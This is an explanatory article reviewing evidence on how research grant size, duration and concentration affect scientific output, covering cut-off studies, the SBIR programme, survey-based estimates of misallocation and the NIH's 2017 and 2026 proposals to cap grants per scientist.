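Wu, Wang and Evans applied the index to more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They released the work as a preprint, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), and published it in *Nature* in 2019. Papers by larger teams were cited more but were less disruptive. The pattern held within disciplines and decades, and when the same author worked in teams of different sizes. Since large grants often pay for large teams, the finding suggested that citation counts had undervalued small grants.

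Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli disputed the finding in 2024. They found that larger teams were more disruptive after controlling for the length of the reference list and the number of citations. Lin, Li and Wu pointed out in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025) that this analysis counted only citations from the first five years, and that small teams' papers take longer to attract notice. When they ran the same model on papers from several years, the advantage of large teams became a disadvantage once papers had had at least ten years to collect citations.

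*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) attributes most of the original result to how the index works. Larger teams cite more references, so a later paper that cites their work is more likely to cite one of those references as well, which moves it from F to B. A longer reference list also increases R, which pushes the index towards zero. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were as long as those of single authors. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted citations over 2 years or 30.

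The deletions may overcorrect, though. A single author's short reference list probably includes the works that the paper depends on most, but a random selection from a larger team's long list may omit such works. Later papers that cite both the team's paper and an omitted work will then no longer count against the team.

Huang and Xie therefore built a new index, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. It rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested it on 1,469 papers that experts had singled out, for example with a Nobel Prize. Depending on the award, the new index ranked such a paper above an ordinary one 94 to 98% of the time, compared with 26 to 79% for the old index. But a paper automatically scores high on the new index if it gets far more citations than the works it cites. Prizewinning papers usually do, and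 larger teams get more citations in general, so the index may partly measure popularity again.

The evidence no longer shows a clear advantage for small teams, and it does not yet show one for large teams. Even if we knew which team size was better, we still would not know the best grant size, because a paper's ten authors may come from ten laboratories that each have a small grant.

### Who gets the large grants

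The most serious problem with all these comparisons is that funders do not choose researchers at random. Suppose Ana has $200,000 a year and publishes ten papers, while Ben has $400,000 and publishes sixteen. The slope between them on a log-log scale is 0.68. If Ben is the better scientist and would have published 12.5 papers on Ana's budget, the extra money added 3.5 papers and the funding exponent b is 0.36. If Ben is a dean with little time for research and would have published only eight on that budget, the extra money doubled his output and b is 1.

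The first case is probably more common, since reviewers favour people who have published a lot. Returns to extra money would then diminish faster than the slopes suggest. The second case also occurs, as with the deans in Quebec. Papers also help scientists win grants, so causation can run the other way.

One remedy is to match researchers with similar records. Aagaard and colleagues summarise a study that compared holders of South African research chairs with equally accomplished researchers who had no chair. Each additional paper cost 22 times as much for the chair holders. Matching works only to the extent that the records capture why the funder chose one person over the other.

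Another remedy is to follow the same researchers as their funding changes. Fortin and Currie compared NSERC grants in two successive four-year periods and found that researchers whose grants rose did not publish more on average. Researchers' publications in the first period predicted their publications in the second much better than changes in their funding did. Some of the benefit of a larger grant may have come too late for the study to measure.

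Mairesse and colleagues did this in more detail with records from 2000 to 2010 for 240 PIs and 1,544 grants at a small, highly selective American university. They credited a paper to a grant if the PI wrote it with a student or postdoc paid by the grant. They compared each PI with the same PI in other years to remove lasting differences in ability, and adjusted statistically for the tendency of past success to attract money.

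In these estimates, doubling a PI's total funding raises the number of papers by about 26% (an exponent of 0.33). It also lowers the papers' average journal impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited, by about 7%. Mairesse and colleagues found no sign that output falls at high levels of funding, as it seemed to in Berg's data. For the same total funding, PIs with more grants published more papers, but in less cited journals. PIs with two grants published more papers, and in more cited journals, when most of the money was in one grant.

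Even with an exponent of 0.33, the formula for the best division gives about 2.8 times as much money to a researcher who is twice as productive as another. Mairesse and colleagues studied an unusually able group and expect the loss of quality to be greater among a more varied set of scientists.

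## Studies that use cut-offs and programme differences to isolate cause

Researchers can use a funding cut-off to separate the effect of a grant from the ability of the person who received it. Suppose a funder ranks 100 applications and has money for 15. The applicants in 15th and 16th place are probably about equally good, and different reviewers might have swapped them, but only the first gets a grant. If applicants just above the cut-off publish twelve papers on average and those just below it publish ten, the grant probably accounts for the two extra papers. Comparing all the winners with all the losers would show a larger gap, because it would include differences in ability.

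Economists call this method regression discontinuity. In a simple version, the analyst fits the equation

outcome = α + τ × award + f(rank) + error,

where award is 1 for winners and 0 for losers, and f(rank) is a smooth curve that allows for better-ranked applicants doing better anyway. The effect of the grant is τ, the size of the jump at the cut-off. The method fails if officials can nudge a favourite over the line, so analysts check that applicants on the two sides looked alike before the decision.

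### Rejected applicants who find other money

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, studied all applications to the NIH for R01 grants from 1980 to 2000. The cut-off does not fully determine who gets funded, because the NIH funds some applications out of order and rejected applicants can try again. One way to allow for this is to divide the jump in output at the cut-off by the jump in the chance of funding. If crossing the cut-off raises the chance of a grant by 50 percentage points and output by half a paper, the estimated effect of a grant is one extra paper.

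Jacob and Lefgren found that an NIH grant of about $1.7 million led to only one more publication (7%) over the next five years. Their explanation is that applicants who are turned down by the NIH often find money elsewhere. If so, the study compares grant winners with researchers who had less funding, not with researchers who had none. If unsuccessful applicants raised an average of $1.2 million from other funders, the extra paper would have cost $0.5 million.

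In that case the grant also adds more papers than the comparison shows, because the $1.2 million that the loser finds would otherwise have gone to somebody else. At one paper per $0.5 million, the NIH's $1.7 million adds about 3.4 papers, but the winner publishes only one more than the loser.

Other comparisons of funded and unfunded researchers also show small effects. Mairesse and colleagues cite a study of New Zealand's Marsden Fund, in which a grant was associated with 3 to 5% more publications a year, and one of the US National Science Foundation, in which winners gained modestly, except for young scientists, who gained more. Young scientists may have fewer other sources of funding, so a grant changes their total funding more. That is a reason to favour applicants with little other support over established applicants with equally good proposals.

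### A small award followed by a large one

The US Small Business Innovation Research programme gives the most direct evidence on grant size, because the same firms can win a small award and then a large one. At the Department of Energy, firms first compete for a Phase 1 award, which was worth up to $150,000 in 2013. It pays for about nine months of work to show that an idea is feasible. Winners may then apply for a Phase 2 award of up to $1 million, paid over two years.

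Howell compared ranked applicants for these awards in *Financing Innovation* (2017). In a report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019), Howell added census records of jobs and pay. The data cover more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013. Competitions averaged 11 applicants and 1.7 awards. Officials ranked the applicants without knowing how many a separate office would fund, so they could not easily place a favourite just above the cut-off. Firms on either side of it were similar in age, location and earlier patents.

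Phase 2 competitions had too few applicants for the same comparison, so for most outcomes Howell compared all the winners with all the losers. If the department chose the better firms, this method makes Phase 2 look more useful than it was.

| Outcome | Effect of a Phase 1 award (up to $150,000) | Effect of a Phase 2 award (up to $1 million more) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of later venture capital | Rises from 10% to 19% | No consistent effect |
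| Patents, weighted by citations | 2.5 times as many | 1.4 to 2 times as many |
| Employees | 19% more | No significant effect |
| Payroll | 29% more | No significant effect |
| Revenue | 15% more | No significant effect |
| Average wages | 11% higher | No significant effect |

The venture capital figures allow a rough estimate of how fast returns diminish. An earlier draft, Howell's *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), gives best estimates of the Phase 2 effect that are zero or slightly negative, and the highest effect consistent with its data is 12 percentage points. Even at 12, the first $150,000 adds 9 points and the next $1 million adds 12. Both awards together therefore provide 7.7 times as much money as the first alone but 2.3 times the effect, which gives a funding exponent b of about 0.4, compared with about zero on the best estimates.

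Howell estimates what would have happened if the department had spent its Phase 2 budget on Phase 1 awards. In 2012 it spent $38 million on 257 Phase 1 awards and $112 million on 111 Phase 2 awards. The Phase 2 money would have paid for about 750 more Phase 1 awards. On the generous assumption that a Phase 2 award increases a firm's chance of getting venture capital by 12 percentage points, the actual split helped about 36 firms get venture capital that they would not have got otherwise. If all the money had gone to Phase 1, the number would have been about 91.

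Howell makes a similar calculation for patents and also gets a gain of about 2.5 times. That figure is less reliable because the calculation treats 1.4 and 2 as the numbers of patents the two awards produce, when they appear to be the ratios of winners' patents to losers'.

Howell warns that the example is not a policy recommendation. Many firms may apply for Phase 1 in the hope of winning Phase 2, so abolishing the large awards could shrink the pool of applicants. Phase 2 also pays for later work, when a firm may focus more on selling its product than on filing patents, although Howell found no effect on revenue either. Making almost four times as many Phase 1 awards would mean funding nearly seven of every 11 applicants, including many far below the line where the study measured the effect. In Howell's data, a firm's rank barely predicts how well it does later, so this is less of a concern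 than it would be if the ranking were accurate.

Phase 2 applicants are also an unusual group. About 37% of Phase 1 winners never apply, rising to 55% among winners that raise venture capital within two years. Some have sold too much of the company to remain eligible, and others no longer think the paperwork is worthwhile. The large award therefore goes mostly to firms that private investors have not backed. These data don't show what $1 million would have done for the firms that didn't apply, though it might have added little for those that had already found private money.

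#### Why the small award works

The award is more likely to help a firm by paying for a prototype, which shows investors whether the technology works, than by signalling that the government thinks well of the firm. Investors have little reason to trust a ranking that does not predict success, and nearly all of the roughly thirty venture capitalists Howell interviewed said that the award had no value as a signal. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that makes wave-energy devices, won a Phase 1 award in May 2011 and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November. Its chief executive said that the proof-of-concept work had helped.

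This explanation implies that a small award is enough only when $150,000 can buy an informative test and private investors are ready to pay for the next step. Basic research has few such investors, so a funder that pays only for pilots may leave good projects without the money to continue.

The larger award may also lead to better work, which patent counts can miss. In the 2014 draft, Howell found that Phase 1 roughly tripled the number of patents within three years but had no effect on how often other patents cited those patents, while Phase 2 raised the odds of being cited at all by 85%. The later report uses citation-weighted patents, a measure that also rises when a firm files more patents of the same quality, so it does not settle whether the larger award improves quality.

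#### Repeat winners and the cost of applying

The benefit of a Phase 1 award falls quickly as a firm wins more of them. Among first-time applicants, winners went on to have about eight times as many citation-weighted patents as losers, compared with about 1.5 times as many among firms with more than two earlier awards from the department. The award multiplied patents by 12 in firms no more than two years old but had no significant effect in older ones. Seven companies had each applied more than 50 times, and officials already doubted whether such "SBIR mills" should keep winning. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's own summary of this research, adds that awards to large, frequent winners seem to displace private investment.

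The estimates leave out a drawback of small awards, which is the time firms spend applying. According to Howell's interviews, one application can take one or two employees two months of full-time work. If all 11 applicants in an average competition spent that much time, they would use 13 to 26 months of work per award. At the average wage in the sample, about $64,000 a year, that time would cost $70,000 to $140,000 for each $150,000 award. Funding more of the same applicants would spread this cost over more awards.

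### How a narrow win leads to more money

Cut-offs can also be used to study how a first funding decision affects later funding. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) used review scores from a €2 billion Dutch programme for researchers who had recently finished their PhDs. The Matthew effect is the sociologist Robert Merton's term for the tendency of early success to bring more success. Applicants just above the cut-off accumulated more than twice as much research funding over the next eight years as those just below it, a difference of €180,000.

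Bol and colleagues found no evidence that winners did better in later competitions because of what they had achieved with the first grant. Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the gap to winners having more resources for further applications and losers no longer competing. According to *Inequality in science funding* (2018), a summary of the study, narrow winners from 2000 to 2008 were also 50% more likely than near-winners to be professors by 2018.

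A funder can therefore concentrate its money without meaning to. Each panel chooses reasonably between two similar applicants and counts the earlier grant as a sign of quality, so the funding gap between them grows. With b = 0.5, dividing three units of money two to one between equally good researchers produces only 1.4% less than dividing them equally. If the loser gives up research and the winner gets all three units, they produce 29% less. On these figures, keeping near-winners in research matters much more than making their grants equal.

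Bol suggests contacting near-winners and encouraging them to apply again, which costs little. Bol also asks whether funders should stop treating earlier grants as a mark of merit, and whether smaller grants to more people would give talented young researchers a better chance.

*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a study of British applicants, found that winners later raised more research income but otherwise had no better academic output overall. Women who won, however, gained more in citations and influence than women who did not. *Early-career setback and future career impact* compared young scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant with those who narrowly won one. The near-misses were more likely to disappear from the NIH system, but those who stayed went on to publish more highly cited work than the winners. Some of that advantage could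 come from less determined people leaving, but the researchers concluded that this could not explain all of it.

### Amount, duration and freedom to fail

Large grants often come with longer terms and fewer conditions, so a good result from a large grant may have little to do with its size. The best-known example is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity that supports leading biomedical scientists at their own universities. The main study of its methods looks at scientists it appointed in the 1990s, when the term was five years (it is now seven). The institute let them change direction, reviewed them leniently the first time, and phased out the money if it did not renew them. An NIH grant usually pays for a specific project for three to five years and stops if the renewal fails.

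*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared Howard Hughes investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. The study gave more weight to the prize-winners whose earlier records most resembled those of the investigators, rather than using a cut-off, and compared how each group's output changed. Appointment as an investigator raised the number of papers by 39% and the number of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier paper, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

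Money alone probably does not explain these results. At the exponent of 0.33 that Mairesse and colleagues estimated, a scientist would need about 2.7 times as much money to publish 39% more papers. In their data, extra money was also associated with publishing in less cited journals, whereas the Howard Hughes investigators' largest gains were in the most-cited papers. Selection could explain part of the gain, since the institute may choose scientists whose promise does not show in their publication records.

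The study compares output per scientist, but a funder also needs to know output per dollar. If the appointment doubled a laboratory's total funding, the investigators would have published about 30% fewer papers per dollar than the comparison group and about the same number of top papers. If it raised total funding by only half, they would have published considerably more top papers per dollar. The case for this kind of support therefore depends on how much of its benefit a funder could get by offering the same terms without the larger budget.

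The US Air Force's own version of the small-business programme provides evidence that the freedom to choose what to propose matters by itself. In its conventional competitions, the Air Force asks for something specific, such as a coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. After 2018 it also ran an open competition in which firms could propose anything they thought it would need. According to the NBER summary, winning an open award raised a firm's chances of having its technology adopted by the military and of getting venture capital, and increased its number of patents. Winning a conventional award had no measurable effect on any of these outcomes.

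Some of the difference arose because the open competition attracted more start-ups. But open awards also had a larger effect on firms that had entered both competitions. Within the conventional programme, awards on less specific topics led to more innovation than awards on narrow ones, which suggests that loosening the conditions helps even when the programme stays the same.

The effect of a grant's duration is harder to isolate. The American stimulus act of 2009 paid for NIH grants with shorter terms and lower budgets than usual. Mairesse and colleagues cite a comparison in which these grants produced about as many citations per million dollars as ordinary NIH grants of the same period. Because they were both smaller and shorter, a gain from smaller budgets could have hidden a loss from shorter terms.

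### Gaps between one grant and the next

A laboratory can lose staff when a grant ends before its renewal arrives. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham and colleagues, 2024) linked NIH grants to the employment records of the people they paid, and compared laboratories whose renewals came at least 30 days late with laboratories whose funding continued. In laboratories with a single R01, a gap made staff 3 percentage points (about 40%) more likely not to be working in the United States afterwards. According to the Good Science Project's summary, graduate students and postdocs were among those affected, and their later earnings may also have been lower.

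Laboratories with other grants could move money around until the renewal came. A second grant therefore works as insurance, a benefit that studies that count papers per dollar do not measure. This supports letting a scientist hold more than one grant, but a second grant is an expensive way to cover a gap. For a laboratory that spends $250,000 a year, covering a three-month gap costs $62,500, while a second four-year grant of the same annual size costs $1 million. If the aim is to keep a trained team together, a fund for bridging gaps would protect about sixteen laboratories for the price of one second grant.

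Short grants make the problem worse because they need more renewals. Over twenty years, a laboratory has to renew three times on five-year grants and nine times on two-year grants. Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* points out that sharp swings in funding affect whom scientists hire, what research they plan and how they spend their time. A funder that spreads its budget by making grants smaller can avoid some of this harm by keeping them long, with less money per year.

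### Measuring the effect of grant size

A cut-off study estimates what a full grant does for an applicant near the cut-off, which is what a funder needs to know when deciding whether to make a sixteenth grant. A funder deciding whether to replace fifteen full grants with thirty half-sized ones instead needs to know how much the first fifteen recipients would lose from halved grants and how much the next fifteen would gain from half a grant each. The strongest applicants may lose more than those near the cut-off, and some of the new recipients would come from well below it.

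Mairesse and colleagues note that studies of the effect of winning a grant usually compare funded and unfunded scientists and ignore how much the funded ones received. In one of the few exceptions, a study of applicants to an Italian biotechnology programme, a 1% increase in funding was associated with a 0.6% increase in output.

Comparing a programme before and after its rules change is a poor way to isolate cause. The Department of Energy raised its Phase 1 awards in steps from $50,000 in 1983 to $200,000 in 2019, and Howell found that their effect on venture capital was 4.7 percentage points in 2000 to 2004 and 18 points in 2009 to 2013. But Howell also found that the awards help more when private investment is scarce, so the larger later effect may come from the state of the market.

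Some American states automatically add money to the federal awards that their small firms win. This allows a better test, because firms in these states receive larger awards for reasons unrelated to their quality. Plausibly Exogenous' *Small Grants* (2021), an entry in a newsletter about research designs, describes how Myers and Lanahan used this variation to study grants from the Department of Energy. They estimated that for each patent a recipient produced, the research led others to produce three more. Comparisons of winners with losers leave out most of this benefit, and would understate the effect of the grant if some of the benefit went to the losers.

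A funder could also draw lots among its winners to decide who gets a full grant and who gets half, but output varies so much between scientists that the experiment would have to be very large. If the standard deviation of paper counts is as large as the mean, it would need about 3,300 scientists in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 7% difference, the size of the effect that Jacob and Lefgren found for an entire R01. Adjusting for each scientist's earlier publications would reduce that number, but few funders make enough grants of one kind to run such a test alone.

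## A survey-based estimate of the best division of research money

Most of the evidence so far counts papers, citations or patents, and nobody knows how much knowledge a paper contains. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, the economists Fabio Bertolotti, Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham use professors' choices about time and money, rather than any count of output, to infer how productive they believe themselves to be. They then work out who should get the funding.

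Their method borrows from the study of firms. Suppose an extra hour of oven time lets a baker make five more loaves, which sell for $4 each. The baker will pay up to $20 for that hour. Someone who knows the price of bread and the most the baker would pay can work out that the hour yields five more loaves, without seeing them baked.

### Trading salary for research money

The data come from a survey of professors at about 150 of the most research-intensive American universities. *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2023) describes the survey in full. The survey team emailed 131,672 professors, and 3.3% completed the survey. Bertolotti and colleagues use the answers of 4,003.

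Each professor considered up to four five-year offers from their own university. Two came with more research money, either $250,000 or $1 million, for a lower salary. A third removed all administrative duties for a lower salary, and a fourth added 20 hours of duties a month for a higher one. For each offer, professors gave the lowest salary they would accept. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for an extra dollar of research money and $68 to avoid an hour of administration. At 10 cents per dollar, $1 million of research money is worth $100,000 in salary, or $20,000 a year over the five years.

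### From the answers to productivity

In the model, a professor's research output is

output = a × money^b × time^(1−b),

where a is productivity, b is the funding exponent, and time is the hours spent on research. Doubling both money and time doubles output. With time fixed, returns to money diminish, so at b = 0.4 doubling the money alone raises output by only 32%. Professors also choose how long to work and how much of that time to spend raising funds, so a guaranteed grant can increase output by freeing hours for research.

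Bertolotti and colleagues estimate the exponent b by assuming that professors divide their time sensibly between research and fundraising. Suppose a professor has $100,000 a year, spends 1,000 hours on research, and could raise $150 in an hour of fundraising. The research hours are then worth $150,000 in forgone funds. Money makes up $100,000 of the $250,000 total, so b is 0.4. The estimates of b are highest in chemistry and engineering and lowest in the social sciences.

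The estimate infers professors' productivity from how much they work. Since extra work is assumed to be unpleasant, someone who puts in long hours must expect those hours to produce a good deal. The salary answers show how professors in general weigh pay, output and effort, which helps set the scale for everyone but doesn't rate each person directly. A professor who enjoys research may therefore look more productive than a colleague who doesn't. Bertolotti and colleagues let tastes vary with an index based on traits such as age, rank and family situation, but this can capture only part of the difference.

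Within broad fields, a professor at the 90th percentile of productivity is about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. Adjusting further for professors' traits lowers the ratio to about 29. Among manufacturing firms, the ratio is usually between 1.5 and 5.

Some of this spread may come from the formula, because the mixture of dollars and hours that a multiplies differs between people. Suppose two professors each have $100,000 and 1,000 research hours and produce the same amount. If b is 0.2 for the first and 0.6 for the second, the first professor's a will be 6.3 times the second's. This does not distort the reallocation results below, which use each person's whole curve.

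### Different people, similar inequality

Bertolotti and colleagues next calculated that output would rise by 130 to 160% if a planner moved guaranteed funding and duties between professors in the same broad field, without changing the totals. This holds whether the planner aims to maximize output or the professors' welfare. Nearly all the gain comes from moving money, since moving duties alone would raise output by about 1%.

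The benefit is much smaller when measured as welfare. Professors' own welfare rises by 3 to 5%, and the value to society by 5 to 16%, assuming that scientists capture a tenth of the value of their work. These totals also include salaries and the burden of work, and each additional unit of one person's output adds less to them.

Only about a quarter of the money moves between professors, but this can make such a difference because many of them have very little. The median professor has $5,000 a year in guaranteed funding and expects to raise another $20,000, while the averages are $52,000 and $94,000. In an invented example of this effect, Dana is four times as productive as Eli, b is 0.4 for both, their research time is fixed, and they share $310,000.

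| Dana's funding | Eli's funding | Dana's output | Eli's output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $300,000 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| $155,000 | $155,000 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 15.0 |
| $300,000 | $10,000 | 15.6 | 1.0 | 16.6 |
| $282,000 | $28,000 | 15.2 | 1.5 | 16.7 |

The split is just as uneven in the third row as in the first, but the third yields twice as much because the money goes to the person who can use it best. Who gets the money can therefore matter more than how evenly a funder spreads it. But an equal split still yields more than giving the $300,000 to one person at random, which yields only 12.2 on average.

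Bertolotti and colleagues similarly find that funding would be about as unequal in the best division as it is now, although the standard deviation of professors' budgets would fall by 18 to 20%. But the average professor's budget is about $70,000 a year above or below its level in the best division, which is nearly half the average budget of $147,000.

The present division is still far better than random. Actual and best funding have a correlation of about 0.8. Based on the published figures, the typical (root-mean-square) gap between them is about $120,000, compared with about $170,000 if everyone received equal shares. But a division closer to the best one does not necessarily produce more, because a shortfall of one dollar reduces output more in a poorly funded laboratory than in a rich one. Bertolotti and colleagues do not report how much equal shares would produce, the figure that would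 be most useful to a funder unable to identify the best researchers.

### Who is underfunded

Underfunded professors are hard to identify. The model's estimate of the best funding for each professor explains 65% of the variation in actual funding, and adding rank, tenure, type of output, age, gender and household raises this to only 69%.

On average, women have about $10,000 a year less than the model would give them and spend about an hour less a week on research. Professors with more recent papers, citations or grants tend to have more money and research time than the model would give them, as one would expect from the Matthew effect. These differences are too small to account for most of the misallocation, so a funder could correct both and still misallocate much of its money.

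Medicine divides its resources better than the other four broad fields. The natural and social sciences now produce less per researcher than medicine, but they would produce more if every field divided its resources as well as the model allows. Much of the evidence on diminishing returns comes from medical research, so it may understate what other fields could gain by choosing recipients better.

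### What the gain would cost

Bertolotti and colleagues estimated the cost of the misallocation by calculating how much extra money would produce the same gain as correcting it, if everyone's guaranteed funding rose by the same percentage. Guaranteed funding would have to roughly triple. Because professors would then raise less money themselves, total funding would rise by about 40%, or $60,000 per professor. That comes to about $14 billion a year for all the professors the survey was meant to represent.

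Two things help explain how 40% more money could raise output by 160% even though returns to money diminish. Professors would spend less time raising funds and about 25% more time on research. Also, the same percentage increase in guaranteed money adds proportionally more to the budgets of people who depend on it, many of whom use it well. The $14 billion is therefore the cost of guaranteed funding, and the same sum awarded through ordinary competitions might achieve much less. If professors did not change how they spend their time, the cost would be about $30 billion.

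### How far to trust the estimate

Bertolotti and colleagues call their figures plausible upper bounds. The professors answered hypothetical questions that had no effect on their salaries. The survey also covered what they would pay for more research money but not how much compensation they would need for losing some, even though the best division takes money away from many of them.

The answers passed several checks. Professors with higher hourly pay offered more to avoid administration, and those who spent more time fundraising offered more for guaranteed funds. To detect people who overstate the value of everything, the survey also asked what they would pay for fast internet at home, and those answers were only weakly related to the research offers. The variables in the model explain 82 to 96% of the variation in the answers, partly because the answers were salaries and current salary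 is one of the variables.

A more serious problem is that the method measures what professors believe about themselves. In 2017 Italy offered €3,000 research grants to assistant and associate professors, with no proposal required. The government ranked applicants by their publications and paid the top 75% of assistants and the top 25% of associates. *Where Do I Stand?* (Bertoni, Brunello and colleagues, 2020) covers the 2,557 eligible researchers in economics, management and statistics. More than a fifth of the associate professors in the bottom quarter applied, while over 30% of those in the top quarter did not.

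Bertoni and colleagues estimate a correlation of only 0.42 between researchers' views of their chances and their actual standing. In a later survey, people below about the 60th percentile tended to rank themselves too high and people above it too low. If the correlation were the same among American professors, and true productivity varied as much as beliefs do, someone who seemed 29 times as productive as a colleague would typically be only about 4 times as productive. The planner would then send much of the money to people who merely rate themselves highly. However, the Italian ranking was also based on publications, so some people who seemed to misjudge themselves may have known something about their work that the ranking missed.

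In the American survey, professors who rate themselves as more productive do publish more and receive more citations. But a professor may be productive because earlier grants paid for a trained team and good equipment, and Bertolotti and colleagues cannot separate this advantage from talent. Hall and Mairesse (2024), in *Explorations of Cumulative Advantage Using Data on French Physicists*, followed about 1,500 physicists and found strong evidence that past advantage raises later productivity. Even long career records may not be enough to cleanly separate talent from accumulated advantage, according to *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records* (2023).

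Whether this matters depends on how far ahead the funder looks. A well-equipped laboratory can do more with next year's money, whatever the reason for its advantage. Over twenty years, though, the same money might have made someone else equally productive, a possibility the model leaves out because it treats productivity as fixed.

A funder could not simply use the same questions to award grants, because applicants would have a reason to exaggerate. Making them actually give up salary would favour those who could afford to. Bertolotti and colleagues consider getting truthful answers at this scale an important next step.

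### Larger grants or longer ones

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) used the same survey to ask what professors would do with grants of different sizes and lengths. Each of 4,175 professors considered a hypothetical grant of $100,000 to $2 million lasting two to ten years, with the size and length chosen at random. They then picked the two most important changes it would allow from a list of five. Expanding current projects was the most common choice (61%), followed by taking more risk (53%), working faster (36%), moving in new directions (33%) and making results more accurate (17%).

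Larger grants shifted professors slightly towards expanding current projects, and smaller ones slightly towards new directions. Doubling the grant raised the share choosing expansion by 1.8 percentage points and lowered the share choosing new directions by 1.1 points. The second result could be chance, given how many effects Myers and Tham tested. Professors had to choose exactly two changes, so their answers show their priorities but not how much new work they would do, and a large grant might pay for more of everything.

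These effects are small compared with the effect of funding more people. With $2 million, a funder could make one large grant or twenty of $100,000. These estimates suggest that about 36% of people with the small grants, or seven of the twenty, would make new directions a priority, compared with about 31% of people with a $2 million grant. The estimates don't show whether $100,000 is enough to get far in a new direction.

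Longer grants made professors less concerned with speed. They also encouraged risk-taking, but only among professors with tenure, who cannot easily lose their jobs. A professor whose contract is up for renewal in two years could still lose the job if a risky project fails, even with an eight-year grant.

Myers and Tham also asked professors how large a longer grant would have to be to be as attractive as a shorter one of a stated size. On average, professors valued $782,000 over three and a half years the same as $607,000 over eight. Allowing for the range of grants on offer, Myers and Tham estimate that professors would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year. Professors valued a 1% larger grant nearly four times as much as a 1% longer one.

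Funders may still have reason to offer longer grants, because if the total stays the same, the extra time costs them little and professors value it somewhat. But the answers suggest that many professors would object to accepting a much smaller grant in exchange for more time. One NIH programme launched in 2015 offered about 30% more time for 10 to 20% less money, and some scientists feared that they would have to lay people off.

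Professors who depend on expensive equipment, raise funds easily or draw part of their salary from grants care more about a grant's size, and those who dislike risk care more about its length. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design probably matters more because it affects who applies than because it affects how the winners do their research. The survey cannot measure the size of the effect on who applies, because the respondents were not applying for real grants.

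## The NIH proposals to cap grants per scientist

In 2017 and again in 2026, the NIH proposed limiting how many grants one scientist can hold. Both times, its officials cited studies of diminishing returns like those described earlier and argued that the same money would achieve more if it were spread among more scientists. They withdrew the first plan after about five weeks and have not yet decided on the second.

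The biologist Bruce Alberts had called for a limit in the journal *Cell* in 1985. He argued that the leader of a growing group spends more time on job applications, accounts and organisation, and so has less time to think about science. University Affairs' *National Institutes of Health introduces cap on number of grants* quotes this reasoning with approval. A cap meant to protect scientists' attention should count the projects and people they supervise, while a cap meant to stop one person from having too much money should count dollars.

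### The Grant Support Index

In May 2017 Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, announced a measure called the Grant Support Index. It gave each grant points for its type, size and complexity, and used points instead of dollars because research costs more in some fields than in others. The limit was 21 points, the equivalent of three R01s led by one scientist alone (NIH, 2017). Scientists above the limit could still apply for another grant, but had to explain how they would get back under it if they won.

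Collins pointed out that 10% of NIH-funded investigators received more than 40% of the money. The NIH expected the limit to affect about 6% of investigators and free up money for about 1,600 new awards. The Good Science Project gives lower figures for the same plan, 3% of researchers and about 900 grants.

Prominent scientists and universities immediately objected. One Harvard researcher told the *Boston Globe* that with a sports team "you want Tom Brady on the field every time", referring to the New England Patriots' star quarterback. The comparison misses the point in dispute, which is closer to how many grants a top scientist should hold at once.

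Other objections were harder to answer. In the NIH's *Launching the Next Generation Researchers Initiative to Strengthen the Biomedical Research Enterprise* (2017), Collins reported concerns about how the index measured research and how it would affect team science, complex trials, research networks and training. Under a points system, a scientist who joins a colleague's project uses up points they could have used for their own. Research Professional News' *NIH scraps plans for a cap on grant numbers* (2017) reports that the critics included NIH advisers.

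On 8 June the NIH dropped the cap and promised money for younger scientists instead. Tabak (2017), *Enhancing Stewardship*, listed the 2016 R01 applications that scored well but went unfunded: 193 from early-stage investigators, 263 from mid-career scientists about to lose all their NIH money, and 75 from mid-career scientists seeking a second grant. Funding all 531 would cost about $210 million a year, or $400,000 each. Funding a new group each year would bring the cost to about $1.1 billion a year after five years.

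The NIH had now said who would benefit but not where the money would come from. More than 950 researchers signed a petition to bring back the index, The Scientist's *Researchers Petition to Bring Back Grant Caps* reported. The petition, *Cap NIH funding for individual Investigators*, pointed out that 70% of NIH-funded scientists had only one R01, so without a limit on the best-funded scientists, the money might come from other modestly funded laboratories. By December the NIH had changed course again and decided to help researchers struggling to keep their laboratories open, whatever their age, according to The Scientist's *NIH Revises Funding Strategy for Young Researchers*.

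### The 2026 proposal

The NIH's *Feedback Sought* (2026) presents the new plan as a return to the questions raised in 2017, but with a simpler rule. A scientist could lead no more than two, three or four RPGs at once, alone or jointly, and every grant would count as one, whatever its size. In its request for comment, the NIH estimated what each cap would release.

| Cap | Share of PIs now above it | Money released | Share of RPG money | Additional grants |
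|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 1.2% | $1.28 billion | 4.8% | 1,900 |
| Three | 3.6% | $2.04 billion | 7.7% | 3,020 |
| Two | 10.7% | $3.53 billion | 13.3% | 5,230 |

The last column uses an assumed cost of about $675,000 a year for each additional grant. Lowering the cap from four to two affects nine times as many people but releases less than three times as much money. This is odd, because a scientist with five grants would lose one under a cap of four and three under a cap of two. The figures make sense if the people with the most grants also hold unusually expensive ones, or if a few people hold very many.

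Counting errors could also inflate estimates of a cap's effect. Collard (2026) warns in *Proposed NIH Cap on RPGs* that public databases may list one award several times. The University of California, San Francisco, where Collard is vice chancellor for research, found in its own records that a cap of three would affect 15 of its PIs and 21 awards.

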